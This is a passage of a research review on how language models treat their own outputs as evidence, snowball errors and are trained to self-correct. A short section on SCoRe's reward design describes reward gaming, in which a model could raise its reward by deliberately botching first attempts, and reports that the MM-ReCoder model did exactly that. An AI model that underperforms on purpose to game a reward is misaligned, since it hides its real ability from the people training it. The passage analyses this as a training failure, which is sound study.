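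The mistake is in the 1 and the 0, which are the expert's chances of opening box 1 when the prize is in box 1 and when it is in box 2. The model's own chance was ½ in both cases, because it didn't know where the prize was. With the correct numbers,

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½.

The do-operator, written do(a), comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality. It means that something has set the value of a without regard to its usual causes. A falling barometer is evidence of rain, but pushing the needle down by hand is not. Statisticians call the first kind of update conditioning and the second intervening. When the action and its outcome are both known, the two give

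conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a),

where ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. The only difference is P(a | θ), the term for the action, which drops out when the model produced the action itself. The term for the outcome stays, so the model can still learn from what it finds in the box.

### When feedback fails to correct the mistake

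Opening the box ends the delusion at once, but less reliable feedback may not. In another example from Ortega and colleagues, a gambling machine has five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. In one simulated run of 20 rounds, a model that conditioned on its own choices pulled the same wrong arm 19 times, although it won only five of the 20 rounds. In three runs where the model treated its choices as interventions, it tried several arms and ended up mostly pulling the best one.

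The first model got stuck because it became more confident in an arm each time it pulled that arm and lost. The expert is six times as likely to pull an arm when that arm is the best one as when a particular other arm is. If the model treats its own pull as the expert's, each pull therefore multiplies the odds in favor of the chosen arm, relative to any other arm, by six. A failure to pay out divides those odds by only three, so they double with each losing pull.

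In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) ran a similar game for 2,000 rounds, varying how often the expert erred and how often the feedback was wrong. In some settings, the model that conditioned on its own choices picked an arm at random and kept pulling it, so it was right only one time in five. A small change in either error rate could determine whether this happened. It was less likely with a less reliable expert, because that expert's choices are weaker evidence. The model that did not treat its own choices as evidence eventually matched the expert whenever the feedback contained any information.

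### A noisy example in text

Suppose a question has two possible answers, X and Y, and authors who answer it in writing are right 90% of the time. A language model that has no idea which is right gives each a probability of 50%. It samples X and writes it down. If it then reads X as an author's statement, the probability that X is right becomes

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

Suppose a model gives answers X and Y a 50% chance each, then writes X. The probability that X is right is still 50%, because the model would have been equally likely to write X if Y were right. But it will continue as if X were 90% certain. For example, it may add supporting details or find that a check confirms X.

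Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) give a similar example in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*. A model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper guesses "Maxwell". The context now contains a statement that Maxwell is the author, and people who wrote such statements in the training data usually had a reason to. The model may therefore repeat the name with more confidence than it had when it guessed.

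In a conversation, the model's own words should drop out of the calculation but the user's should not. If the user writes x₁, the model x₂ and the user x₃, the correct update is

P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(θ) × P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂),

where θ is whatever the user knows and the model doesn't. The model's x₂ appears only as part of what the user was responding to. If the user replies "No, it wasn't Maxwell", that reply is evidence, while the earlier guess is not.

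The rule does not apply when writing something makes it true. If a model names a character in its own story Anna, the character's name is Anna from then on. Ortega and colleagues stress that the correct update depends on what causes what. In the box game, the prize's location is set before the choice, but if opening a box put the prize there, the choice would be conclusive evidence of the prize's location.

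### Doesn't the answer reflect what the model knows?

If a model is right on most questions of some kind, its answer to the next one is good evidence for someone else reading it, much as a well-informed person's answer would be. But the model sampled that answer from probabilities that already reflect its knowledge, so using the answer to raise those probabilities counts the same knowledge twice.

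Suppose the model in the last example gives X a probability of 70% and Y 30%, and these figures are accurate. If it samples X and reads it as an author's statement, its confidence in X rises to 95%. If it samples Y, its confidence in Y rises from 30% to 79%, so it now favors the answer it had thought less likely. Over many such questions, the sampled answer would be right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but the model's confidence in it would average 91%.

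The argument is weaker for a model that reasons before it answers. Someone who has multiplied 17 by 24 on paper has good reason to be more confident in the result than before, even without new information from anyone else. A reasoning trace can likewise contain results that the model could not have worked out in a single step. The theory doesn't account for this because it assumes the model has already drawn every conclusion from what it knows. The double-counting objection therefore applies more to a bare guess than to an answer reached through a long calculation. Even then, the working is only as trustworthy as the model is accurate, and the model may be less accurate than a human author.

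### When the delusion does not arise

Self-delusion requires a fact that is hidden from the model but influenced the people whose behavior it learned from. If the model's input includes a label showing which box holds the prize, its choice of box gives no further evidence about where the prize is. Conditioning on the choice then gives the same result as intervening on it. The same applies when a passage in the context answers the user's question.

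*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) predicts that when the context reveals only part of the hidden fact, there will be little delusion if most of the evidence comes from how the world responds, and a great deal if most of it comes from the expert's choices. The paper describes drivers who have heard a forecast of ice and slow down even where they can't see any. A self-driving car that learned from these drivers but doesn't have the forecast could conclude from its own high speed that the road is free of ice.

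Vuorio and colleagues distinguish self-delusion from a more familiar problem with imitation, which can occur without any hidden fact: small errors lead the imitator into situations that its training data did not cover. Self-delusion can affect even a model that predicts its training data perfectly, so Douglas and colleagues argue that neither a larger model nor more data of the same kind would remove it.

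### Training on the model's own actions

Ortega and colleagues propose counterfactual teaching, in which the model acts during training and is then told what the expert would have done. In the box game, the model predicts the expert's choice and picks a box itself. The expert then reveals the right box, and training raises the probability the model gives that choice. The game continues from the model's own pick, whether or not it was right. Because the model's picks in these games are unrelated to the prize's location, the model learns not to treat them as evidence of where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues prove that, with enough training, a sufficiently flexible model will treat its own past actions as interventions.

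A model cannot learn this from recorded examples, because they don't show what the expert would have done after a different action. Adding the model's own uncorrected text to its training data would only confirm its mistakes.

Swamy and colleagues tested a similar form of training on simulated robots that had to run at a target speed. Only the expert knew the target. Learners that only imitated recordings did sharply worse when they could see their last five steps, even though this history should help them work out the target. Learners that received the expert's corrections on their own actions did not decline sharply.

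Douglas and colleagues prove that the model does not need the expert if it trains on the actual results of its own actions. They tested this with a small model and a simulated padlock that opens when 15 switches are in the right positions. Ten of the positions were the same in every game, while the other five varied and only the expert knew them. After learning from the expert's games, the model predicted that the lock would open once it had flipped the last switches, because the lock had always opened for the expert at that point.

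The researchers measured how far the model's estimate of the chance that the lock would open was from the true probability. Before retraining, the measure was 1.3863, the value for a model that assigns certainty to an event with a one in four chance. Retraining on the model's own games made its estimates more realistic, reducing the measure to 0.1773, but the share of games in which it found the right combination rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

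### A prediction about reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also trains a language model on its own outputs. If the reward depends on a correct final answer, a model that builds on a bad guess as fact will often go unrewarded, so the theory predicts that such training weakens self-delusion. Douglas and colleagues expect this from further training on a model's own outputs in general, including training on human preferences. The effect seems less certain for preference training, because raters may prefer a confident, consistent reply to one in which the model abandons its first guess.

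The evidence so far is mixed. The reasoning models Tsui tested had little or no self-correction blind spot, as the theory predicts, though they may just have learned a habit of checking. But in Kumaran's experiment, seeing its own answer affected o1-preview, the reasoning model, more than any other model.

Corrections from someone who knows the answer can also make a model less accurate. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model on 800 correct solutions that the model had written itself. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 problems fell only slightly, from 54.8% to 51.0%, when it had written the solutions without help, but fell to 20.2% when it had written them with a correct solution in view. The solutions written with help expressed much less doubt but were also about a sixth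 as long, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of less doubt from that of shorter reasoning.

The researchers then tried a method close to counterfactual teaching. The model wrote its own solutions, and a copy of it that could see the correct solution scored each token. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 40% of its original value. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers raised accuracy from 54.7% to 56.0%. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of this kind of training, explain that a teacher that knows the answer doesn't need words such as "wait" and "maybe", and so discourages them. The student, which doesn't know the answer, still needs the search that those words introduce. Counterfactual teaching can stop a model from treating its guesses as evidence, but it still trains the model to imitate a teacher that already knows the answer.

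### How well the theory fits language models

Neither Ortega's nor Douglas's group tested the theory on a full-scale language model. Real models do not explicitly calculate probabilities for hidden facts. Training only pushes their predictions toward what such a calculation would give, and they may still be far from it.

Some of the experiments also don't fit the simplest version of the theory. If a model failed to distinguish its own text from other people's, it should trust both equally. But the Gemma model in Kumaran's study relied on a visible answer only when the answer was presented as its own, and Tsui's models corrected errors in the user's message but not the same errors in their own turn.

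The way training conversations are written could reconcile these results with the theory. In a typical example, the user asks because they don't know something, and someone who does writes the reply. A model could learn from this that text in its own turn is especially reliable. The markers that separate the turns would then strengthen the delusion instead of preventing it. This is a conjecture, but it would also explain why the blind spot is smaller in models trained on traces full of mistakes and corrections.

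Models also have more evidence available than the theory assumes. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked Claude models which word came to mind when they read a sentence, but prefilled their answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked afterwards whether they had meant to say it, the models usually called it an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, adding the internal pattern for "bread" to the model's activations while it read the sentence. This made Claude Opus 4.1 more likely to accept the word as intended. Adding the pattern after the prefilled word had no such effect, so the model was evidently using its earlier internal state and not just the text.

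A model can therefore sometimes tell its own words from planted ones, though Lindsey found such abilities highly unreliable. To avoid self-delusion, the model would also have to give its own words no weight as evidence, which the experiment did not test.

Douglas and colleagues describe a related mistake, in which a model is wrong about how it will act later. In their example, players choose a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. Among players who choose at random, only a quarter of those who start with a diamond win. A model that learns from these players and imitates the winners will therefore start with a heart two times out of three. But if it started with a diamond, it would choose two more and win, because every winner who started with a diamond did the same. Its first move suits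 the average player's later choices instead of its own.

Predicting text also involves inferring what kind of author wrote it. A careless mistake early in a document suggests a careless author, who will probably make more. A model that treats its own mistake as the same kind of evidence may continue as a careless author would, which makes further errors more likely.

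## Errors that make further errors more likely

Once a model has given a wrong answer, it may make further false claims to support it. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could recognize such claims as false. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were given three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, on whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of 12 flights connected two cities. The right answer was always "yes" for the numbers and "no" for the senators and flights, so a model had to invent something, such as a factor or a flight, to defend a wrong answer.

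The models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No". ChatGPT was wrong 60% of the time and GPT-4 83%. For example, GPT-4 denied that 9677 is prime and then claimed that 13 × 745 = 9677, although the product is 9685. In a new conversation, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. When the models were asked about their false claims in new conversations, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its own as false and GPT-4 87%, averaged over the three sets of questions. ChatGPT's rate varied from 37% for claims about factors to 97% for claims about flights.

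A model can do only a limited amount of computation before each token. Zhang and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that this is too little to test a large number for primality or search a network of flights. The opening "Yes" or "No" is then largely a guess, and the explanation has to fit it. When the prompt added "Let's think step by step", the average error rate fell to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4. But snowballing persisted, and 55 of GPT-4's 58 remaining errors included a false claim that the model could recognize as false when asked about it separately.

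The recognition test could overstate what a model knew. For factors and flights, the right reply to the follow-up question was always "no", so a model that tended to reject such claims would do well even without knowing they were false. ChatGPT had no such tendency with factors, since it accepted most of the false factors it had given. To rule out the tendency in GPT-4, the researchers would have needed to ask about true claims as well.

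### Runs of false claims

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for snowballing in longer texts. Four Qwen3 models wrote answers on 401 topics with thinking off, and Claude searched the web to label each factual claim as supported or unsupported. The relative risk is

P(next claim unsupported | this one unsupported) / P(next claim unsupported | this one supported).

It rose from 1.28 for the smallest model to 2.85 for the largest. But a model that knows little about a topic will make many unsupported claims in a row even if none of them leads to the next. To reduce this problem, Chakrabarti also ran the analysis on only the answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims. The table shows how often the next claim was unsupported in these answers.

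| Model | After a supported claim (%) | After an unsupported claim (%) | Difference (points) | Relative risk, mixed answers | Relative risk, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74 | 80 | 6 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48 | 68 | 20 | 1.40 | 1.93 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39 | 60 | 21 | 1.54 | 2.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29 | 50 | 21 | 1.71 | 2.85 |

Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models snowball faster. The evidence is the rate of unsupported claims, which is higher after an unsupported claim than after a supported one. The ratio between these two rates grows with model size, but the difference mostly doesn't. From 1.7 billion parameters upward, the difference is about 20 percentage points at every size, and the ratio grows because the rate after a supported claim falls. In the smallest model that rate was already so high that the ratio could not have exceeded 1.35, even if every claim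 after an unsupported one had also been unsupported.

Looking only at mixed answers also doesn't fully control for difficulty. An answer about a scientist may start with well-known discoveries and move on to obscure details of her childhood, where several claims in a row are likely to be wrong.

Chakrabarti also intervened between one unsupported claim and the next by adjusting the model's token probabilities using those of a larger model. This prevented 21% to 60% of the second unsupported claims. The intervention is closer to a causal test, but the larger model may have contributed its own knowledge. The first claim also stayed in the context, so the result doesn't show what would have happened without it.

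### How long a model should last without a mistake

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, controlled the earlier errors directly. As a baseline, they consider a model that gets each step right with the same probability p, regardless of what came before, and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of completing t steps without a mistake is pᵗ. Setting this equal to a required success rate s gives the number of steps it can manage, which they call the horizon length:

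H = ln(s) / ln(p).

With p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, H is (−0.6931) / (−0.01005), or about 69 steps. With p = 0.999, H is about 693 steps.

If a model's error rate rises as it works, its first mistake is likely to come sooner. With a constant error rate of 1% per step, the chance of a perfect run falls below 50% at step 69. If the rate starts at 1% but rises by 0.1 percentage points per step because the context is getting longer, this happens at step 29, when the error rate is still only 3.8%.

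The result is different if earlier errors raise the error rate, an effect that Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Suppose the rate starts at 1% and each error adds two percentage points to it for all later steps. The model still has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, since the rate stays at 1% until the first one. But by step 100 its average error rate is about 7%, and it has made an average of 3.1 errors, compared with one at a constant 1% rate. To detect self-conditioning, researchers therefore have to look at what happens after the first error.

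### A running total with mistakes in its history

In Sinha's task, the prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the user gives a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and states only the new total. If the user gives "alone" (46) and then "doubt" (−64), the correct totals are 46 and −18. The model needs no plan or outside knowledge, because the user chooses the words and the prompt contains the numbers.

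The researchers tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. By the formula, a model with constant accuracy would fall below 50% only if its accuracy on each turn was below about 95.5%.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so one mistake did not automatically make later turns wrong. The decline could come from the length of the context or from the mistakes in it.

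To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, making a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than on the first turn even when the history contained no errors, which points to an effect of length. It fell further as the share of errors increased. Because the researchers set that share, this result avoids the problem of difficult topics in Chakrabarti's study.

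Larger models were more accurate over many turns. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect after 100 turns when the history contained no errors. Errors in the history still lowered their accuracy, so scale did not remove self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues suggest a link with in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. A history full of wrong totals is also a set of examples, and larger models are better at continuing patterns in their context.

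The researchers also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic work by reading published descriptions of failed runs by agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. Failures resembling self-conditioning made up about 20% of those on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world). In one failed run, an agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant products. The percentages are rough because an agent can also repeat a useless action when it doesn't know what else to do.

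### Trimming the history and checking every turn

If earlier mistakes cause later ones, hiding the earlier ones from the model should help. Sinha and colleagues let Gemma 3 12B see only its most recent turns, and the fewer turns it saw, the longer it stayed accurate. Hiding old turns suits the running-total task because the model needs only the last total and the new word. In a task that depends on something from 50 turns earlier, it could remove necessary information.

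Asking the models to check themselves worked less well. At each turn, the prompt instructed them to verify the previous total and, if necessary, add up the whole history again. Gemma 3 models that reasoned step by step became more accurate in the early turns, but the checks filled their context sooner, and accuracy then collapsed more sharply. Qwen3 models with thinking enabled hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Taking a majority vote among several answers at each turn helped only slightly.

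### Exposure bias

An older term for part of this problem is exposure bias, from *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015). During ordinary training, a language model predicts each word of a human-written text from the words before it. In use, it continues from its own words. An early mistake can therefore lead it into contexts it never saw in training, where it is likely to make more mistakes.

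One remedy is to mix some of the model's own words into the training text, but the next word from the human text may then no longer fit. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the human sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk". The fifth word of the human sentence is "walk", so training pushes the model to write "walk" again. Their method starts with ordinary training, then gradually lets the model write more of each sentence. It uses reinforcement learning to reward the complete result for its similarity to a human reference. The method improved summaries, translations and image captions.

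Zhang and colleagues think exposure bias probably causes snowballing. But unfamiliar contexts alone would explain only why a model does worse, not why GPT-4 wrote an orderly defense of its wrong answer. Self-delusion, in which the model takes its own answer as evidence, predicts such a defense more directly.

### Why did thinking help?

Self-conditioning disappeared when Sinha and colleagues turned on thinking in the Qwen3 models. Accuracy at turn 100 was about the same no matter how many errors the history contained, even when every earlier total was wrong.

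They offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards success at the task, so it may weaken a model's tendency to continue whatever is in its context. Alternatively, removing the reasoning traces from earlier turns may help the model work through each new turn independently. In the traces they read, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers, which fits the second explanation.

Neither explanation seems sufficient by itself. Qwen3 is the same model with thinking on or off, and it still followed earlier errors with thinking off, so reinforcement learning had not removed the tendency altogether. The history also contained no old traces in that mode, yet the wrong totals still led to further errors. The other difference is that a thinking model writes new working before it answers. In this task, it can add up all the user's words again and ignore its earlier totals.

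Ordinary step-by-step reasoning did not have the same benefit. Gemma 3 models still followed earlier errors when the researchers filled their history with faulty, program-written working. This result doesn't settle which explanation is right, because these models differed from the Qwen3 thinking models in both training and history. The researchers also tried removing the old working, but the models then stopped reasoning step by step.

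A more direct test would leave faulty traces from earlier turns in a reasoning model's context. If those errors lowered its accuracy, removing old traces would be an important part of the protection. A drop in accuracy is plausible, because in Yang's experiments a bad start within the current trace often misled the R1-Distill models.

### Conversations that take a wrong turn

Thinking gave no comparable protection in a test of ordinary conversations. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 instructions for six kinds of task, including programming, math and summarizing documents, into pieces. In more than 200,000 simulated conversations, 15 models received either the complete instruction at once or one piece per message. One math problem started with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Only later messages gave the number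 of snowballs he needed, how many he could make in an hour and how quickly they melted.

Scores were 39% lower on average when the instruction arrived in pieces over several messages. Giving all the pieces in a single message lowered scores by only about 5%, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The models also became much less reliable, as the gap between their best and worst attempts at an instruction more than doubled. Their best attempts got 16% worse. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others.

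Laban and colleagues attribute much of this to premature answers. A model that answers before it has all the details must guess the missing ones, and it may keep those guesses after the user has supplied the facts. On programming and math tasks, the average score was 30.9 out of 100 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. Even correct programs were 27% longer than those written from a complete instruction, perhaps because they kept parts of earlier attempts. The experiment did not control when the models answered, so other differences between the conversations may explain some of the gap in scores.

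Another of their tests comes closer to isolating the harm. After the last piece, the user sent a message that repeated all the pieces. This raised GPT-4o's average score on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, but the model scored 90.9 when the same list was the first message. It had all the information in one message both times, so the earlier conversation must have lowered its score by about 14 points. Some of that drop could be due to the conversation's length rather than the wrong answers in it. According to *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026), other researchers found that leaving out all of a model's earlier replies sometimes does not make the conversation worse.

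*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) instead attributes the loss to models misunderstanding what the user means, not to a lack of ability. Its remedy, a second model that turns the user's vague messages into explicit instructions, significantly reduced the loss. The two accounts are compatible, since a misunderstanding can cause the first wrong answer and relying on that answer can then keep the model from recovering.

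Laban and colleagues recommend that users ask the model to collect everything they have told it, then take the result to a new conversation. This removes the model's answers but keeps the user's information, whereas restarting a single trace removes only the model's reasoning.

### Inherited errors and new ones

A step can be wrong because the model made a new mistake or because it correctly continued from an old one. Serval (2026) examined this distinction in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, using a 400-step bookkeeping task for Qwen3-8B with thinking off. For each record, the model had to raise a counter by one, copy a code, add two numbers and report any code it had seen before.

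In the basic version, the counter was never wrong in 20 runs. The rate of first mistakes in recognizing repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it. The rate still rose when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind. Self-conditioning therefore cannot explain the whole decline in accuracy, although this comparison includes only five late errors on each of the two machines he used.

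Serval then raised the counter by ten in one of the model's own lines. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong value. The task required the model to carry the counter forward, so it was still adding one correctly each time, and Sinha's measure would count those later steps as correct. When Serval put the correct value before each later message, the counter was right again within two steps in every run.

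Irrelevant text before each record also caused counter errors in 15 of 20 200-step runs. No errors occurred when every message included a reminder of the correct value. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, four then stayed correct to the end and five never recovered.

Inherited errors are also common in longer practical work. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tests models on data analysis over many turns. Problems specific to long tasks, such as forgetting a result or using the wrong version of the data, accounted for 52% to 69% of each model's errors, with GPT-5.4 at the low end and Kimi-K2.6 at the high end. The most common of these problems was an otherwise correct step that used a wrong result from an earlier turn.

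Removing an error from an agent's history can do harm if the error's effects remain elsewhere. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue 319 unfinished planning tasks in which an agent had entered a wrong value. The models got 66% of the next few entries right when a note identified the mistake and gave the correct value, and 51% when the note was uninformative. When the researchers rewrote the history as if the agent had entered the correct value, but left the wrong one in place, the share of correct entries fell from 50% to 44%.

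In a second experiment, the researchers controlled whether an agent's change to a database was really there and whether the history reported success or failure. When the change was missing, a false report of success lowered the share of completed tasks from 45% to 28%. When the change was present, a true report of success raised it from 38% to 49%.

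## Training models to revise their answers

Reminders and edited histories work around a model's reliance on what it has already written. Training might remove that reliance, but the attempts described so far had mixed results. Tsui's fine-tuning taught a model to correct injected errors, while Kang's corrective traces barely changed how often models corrected their own errors. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, investigated why training on examples of corrections falls short and developed SCoRe, which uses rewards instead.

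### What goes wrong with examples

In their main experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved a problem from the MATH set, then was told that its solution might contain an error and asked to correct any error it found. It got no feedback on whether the solution was right. The researchers collected many of these two-attempt conversations to create training examples. One method, STaR, keeps only the conversations in which the model turned a wrong answer into a right one. Another, Pair-SFT, joins a wrong solution to a right one for the same problem, as if the model had revised it. The researchers also tried adding examples in which both attempts were right, to teach the model to leave right answers alone.

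The table gives percentages of 500 test problems. It includes SCoRe for comparison.

| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR, with right answers kept | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT, with right answers kept | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
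| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Before training, the model revised too readily, perhaps because the request hinted at an error. It abandoned 30% of its right answers and corrected fewer than 10% of its wrong ones. STaR made it abandon even more right answers. That problem was solved by adding examples of right answers left unchanged, but the number of corrections halved. With the same examples added, the Pair-SFT model no longer corrected any wrong answers or changed any right ones to wrong.

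Kumar and colleagues identify two causes. The first is that the examples contain the mistakes the model made before training, and training changes which mistakes it makes. As Pair-SFT training went on, the model became better at correcting the original model's first attempts and worse at correcting its own. Similarly, in programming tests with Gemini 1.0 Pro, Pair-SFT raised the model's score at repairing PaLM 2's faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, but reviewing its own programs lowered its accuracy from 56.1% to 54.3%. A model can therefore be better at correcting another model's errors simply because it has practiced on errors of that kind.

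The other cause is what the researchers call behavior collapse, in which the model learns to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged. When they compared the two attempts, they found that the fine-tuned models often made no edits.

### Why a reward for the right answer is not enough

Reinforcement learning keeps the model from training on outdated mistakes, because it practices correcting the ones it currently makes. But when Kumar and colleagues rewarded correct second attempts, both attempts improved together and the gap between them did not grow. The model soon learned to rarely change its answer.

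To see why, suppose three models work on 100 training problems, each right attempt earns one point, and all three end with 80 right answers. The last column includes a two-point bonus for each correction.

| Behavior | Right at first | Right at the end | Points, final answers only | Points, both attempts | Points, both attempts and bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers well at once, changes nothing | 80 | 80 | 80 | 160 | 160 |
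| Answers less well, corrects 30 | 50 | 80 | 80 | 130 | 190 |
| Always answers wrongly at first, corrects 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 240 |

If only final answers count, all three earn 80 points, so revising has no advantage over answering well on the first attempt. If both attempts count, revising earns 130 points, while answering well on the first attempt earns 160. Kumar and colleagues argue that the advantage of revising appears only on new problems, where skill at revising carries over but answers learned for the training problems do not.

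SCoRe therefore adds a bonus to the reward for the second attempt,

b = α(r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one. A correction earns α points, spoiling a right answer costs α points, and an attempt that stays right or stays wrong earns no bonus. With α = 2, as in the table, the model that corrects 30 answers overtakes the one that changes nothing.

The table's last row shows a danger in this design. The total reward is r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁), or (1 + α)r₂ + (1 − α)r₁. If α is above 1, as Kumar and colleagues recommend, a correct first attempt lowers the total, so a model could get a higher reward by deliberately getting its first attempt wrong. Their model did not learn to do this, since its first-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0%. A penalty for moving too far from the original model's behavior may have helped.

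*MM-ReCoder* (2026), a study of models that write code to reproduce charts, did run into this problem. A bonus of 0.1 led the model to produce extremely poor first attempts. Counting the first attempt's score in the reward partly stopped this, but second attempts were then no better than first attempts on average. In another version of the training, the model repeated its first output in 63% of cases.

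### SCoRe's two stages and their results

In its first stage, SCoRe rewards only the second attempt and keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. It maximizes the average of

r₂ − β × D(first attempts now, first attempts originally),

where D measures how far the model's probabilities for first attempts have moved and β sets the size of the penalty. The model cannot easily earn more by answering better at once, so it has to earn more by revising. The second stage trains both attempts together, with the bonus for improvement.

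In one of the paper's examples, the model had to find the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. It correctly reduced the problem to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 but gave the remainder as 1. On its second attempt, it replaced the 8 with 1, since both leave the same remainder when divided by 7. This reduced the product to 24, and the model correctly gave the remainder as 3.

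Reviewing answers lowered the original model's accuracy on MATH by 11.2 points but raised the SCoRe model's by 4.4. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, so on MATH the model mainly learned when to leave an answer alone. Corrections rose only from 23 problems to 29 out of 500, but there were also fewer wrong first answers to correct, and the share corrected rose from 9.7% to 14.5%.

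On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, corrections contributed more. They rose from 7.9% to 15.2% of all tasks, while spoiled answers fell from 4.9% to 3.0%, so the net gain from review rose from 3.0 to 12.2 percentage points.

Part of SCoRe's higher final accuracy comes from better first answers, which ordinary reinforcement learning also provides. When the researchers trained the model on single attempts, it solved 61.8% of the MATH problems at first and 59.4% after reviewing its answers. SCoRe's final score was 2.6 points above that first score, but required a second attempt. The extra computation can be worthwhile. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote gained 7.4 points when all the solutions were independent, and 10.5 points when half of them were revisions of the other half.

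Leaving out the first stage reduced the gain from review on MATH from 4.4 points to 2.2, and leaving out the bonus reduced it to 2.6. Each difference is about ten problems. The researchers trained only one round of revision, so further rounds may help less.

Rewards can strengthen corrections only if the model sometimes makes them. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tested this in Korean, in which the models reasoned poorly. After reinforcement learning, the models received wrong solutions to 100 GSM8K and 100 MATH problems. The training had not taught them to correct such solutions or improved their Korean reasoning. *MM-ReCoder* likewise attributes its model's repeated outputs to the original model's inability to correct itself.

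### Practice at recovering from a bad start

SCoRe trains a model to revise a finished answer. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, trained one to recover in the middle of a trace. They were addressing a more general problem, which is that models learn little from problems they almost always solve. The reinforcement learning they used compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones, so a model that succeeds 16 times out of 16 learns nothing. The strength of the learning signal depends on √(p(1 − p)), where p is the chance of success. This is 0.22 when p is 95% and peaks at 0.5 when p is 50%.

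The researchers had a 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model attempt each of 7,500 MATH training problems 128 times. On 2,147 of the problems, it failed between one and seven times. They took one failed attempt at each of these, cut it off at a point from which the model recovered about half the time, and trained the model to continue from there. In a version that used less compute, they cut every failed attempt halfway.

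Average accuracy on five math tests with no planted beginning rose from 40.6% to 44.5%. Ordinary training on the same problems raised it only to 40.7%, while training on an equal number of new, harder problems raised it to 44.0%.

Kim and colleagues measured recovery on 131 test problems that every model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Each model continued from the first 10% to 90% of its own attempts. The table gives accuracy in percent when models continued from the first 30%.

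| Training | No beginning given | Beginning of a failed attempt | Beginning of a successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 38.3 | 70.3 |
| Ordinary, same problems | 51.9 | 38.8 | 68.4 |
| Ordinary, harder problems | 53.1 | 36.2 | 72.2 |
| Failed beginnings, even chance of recovery | 53.4 | 46.9 | 65.5 |
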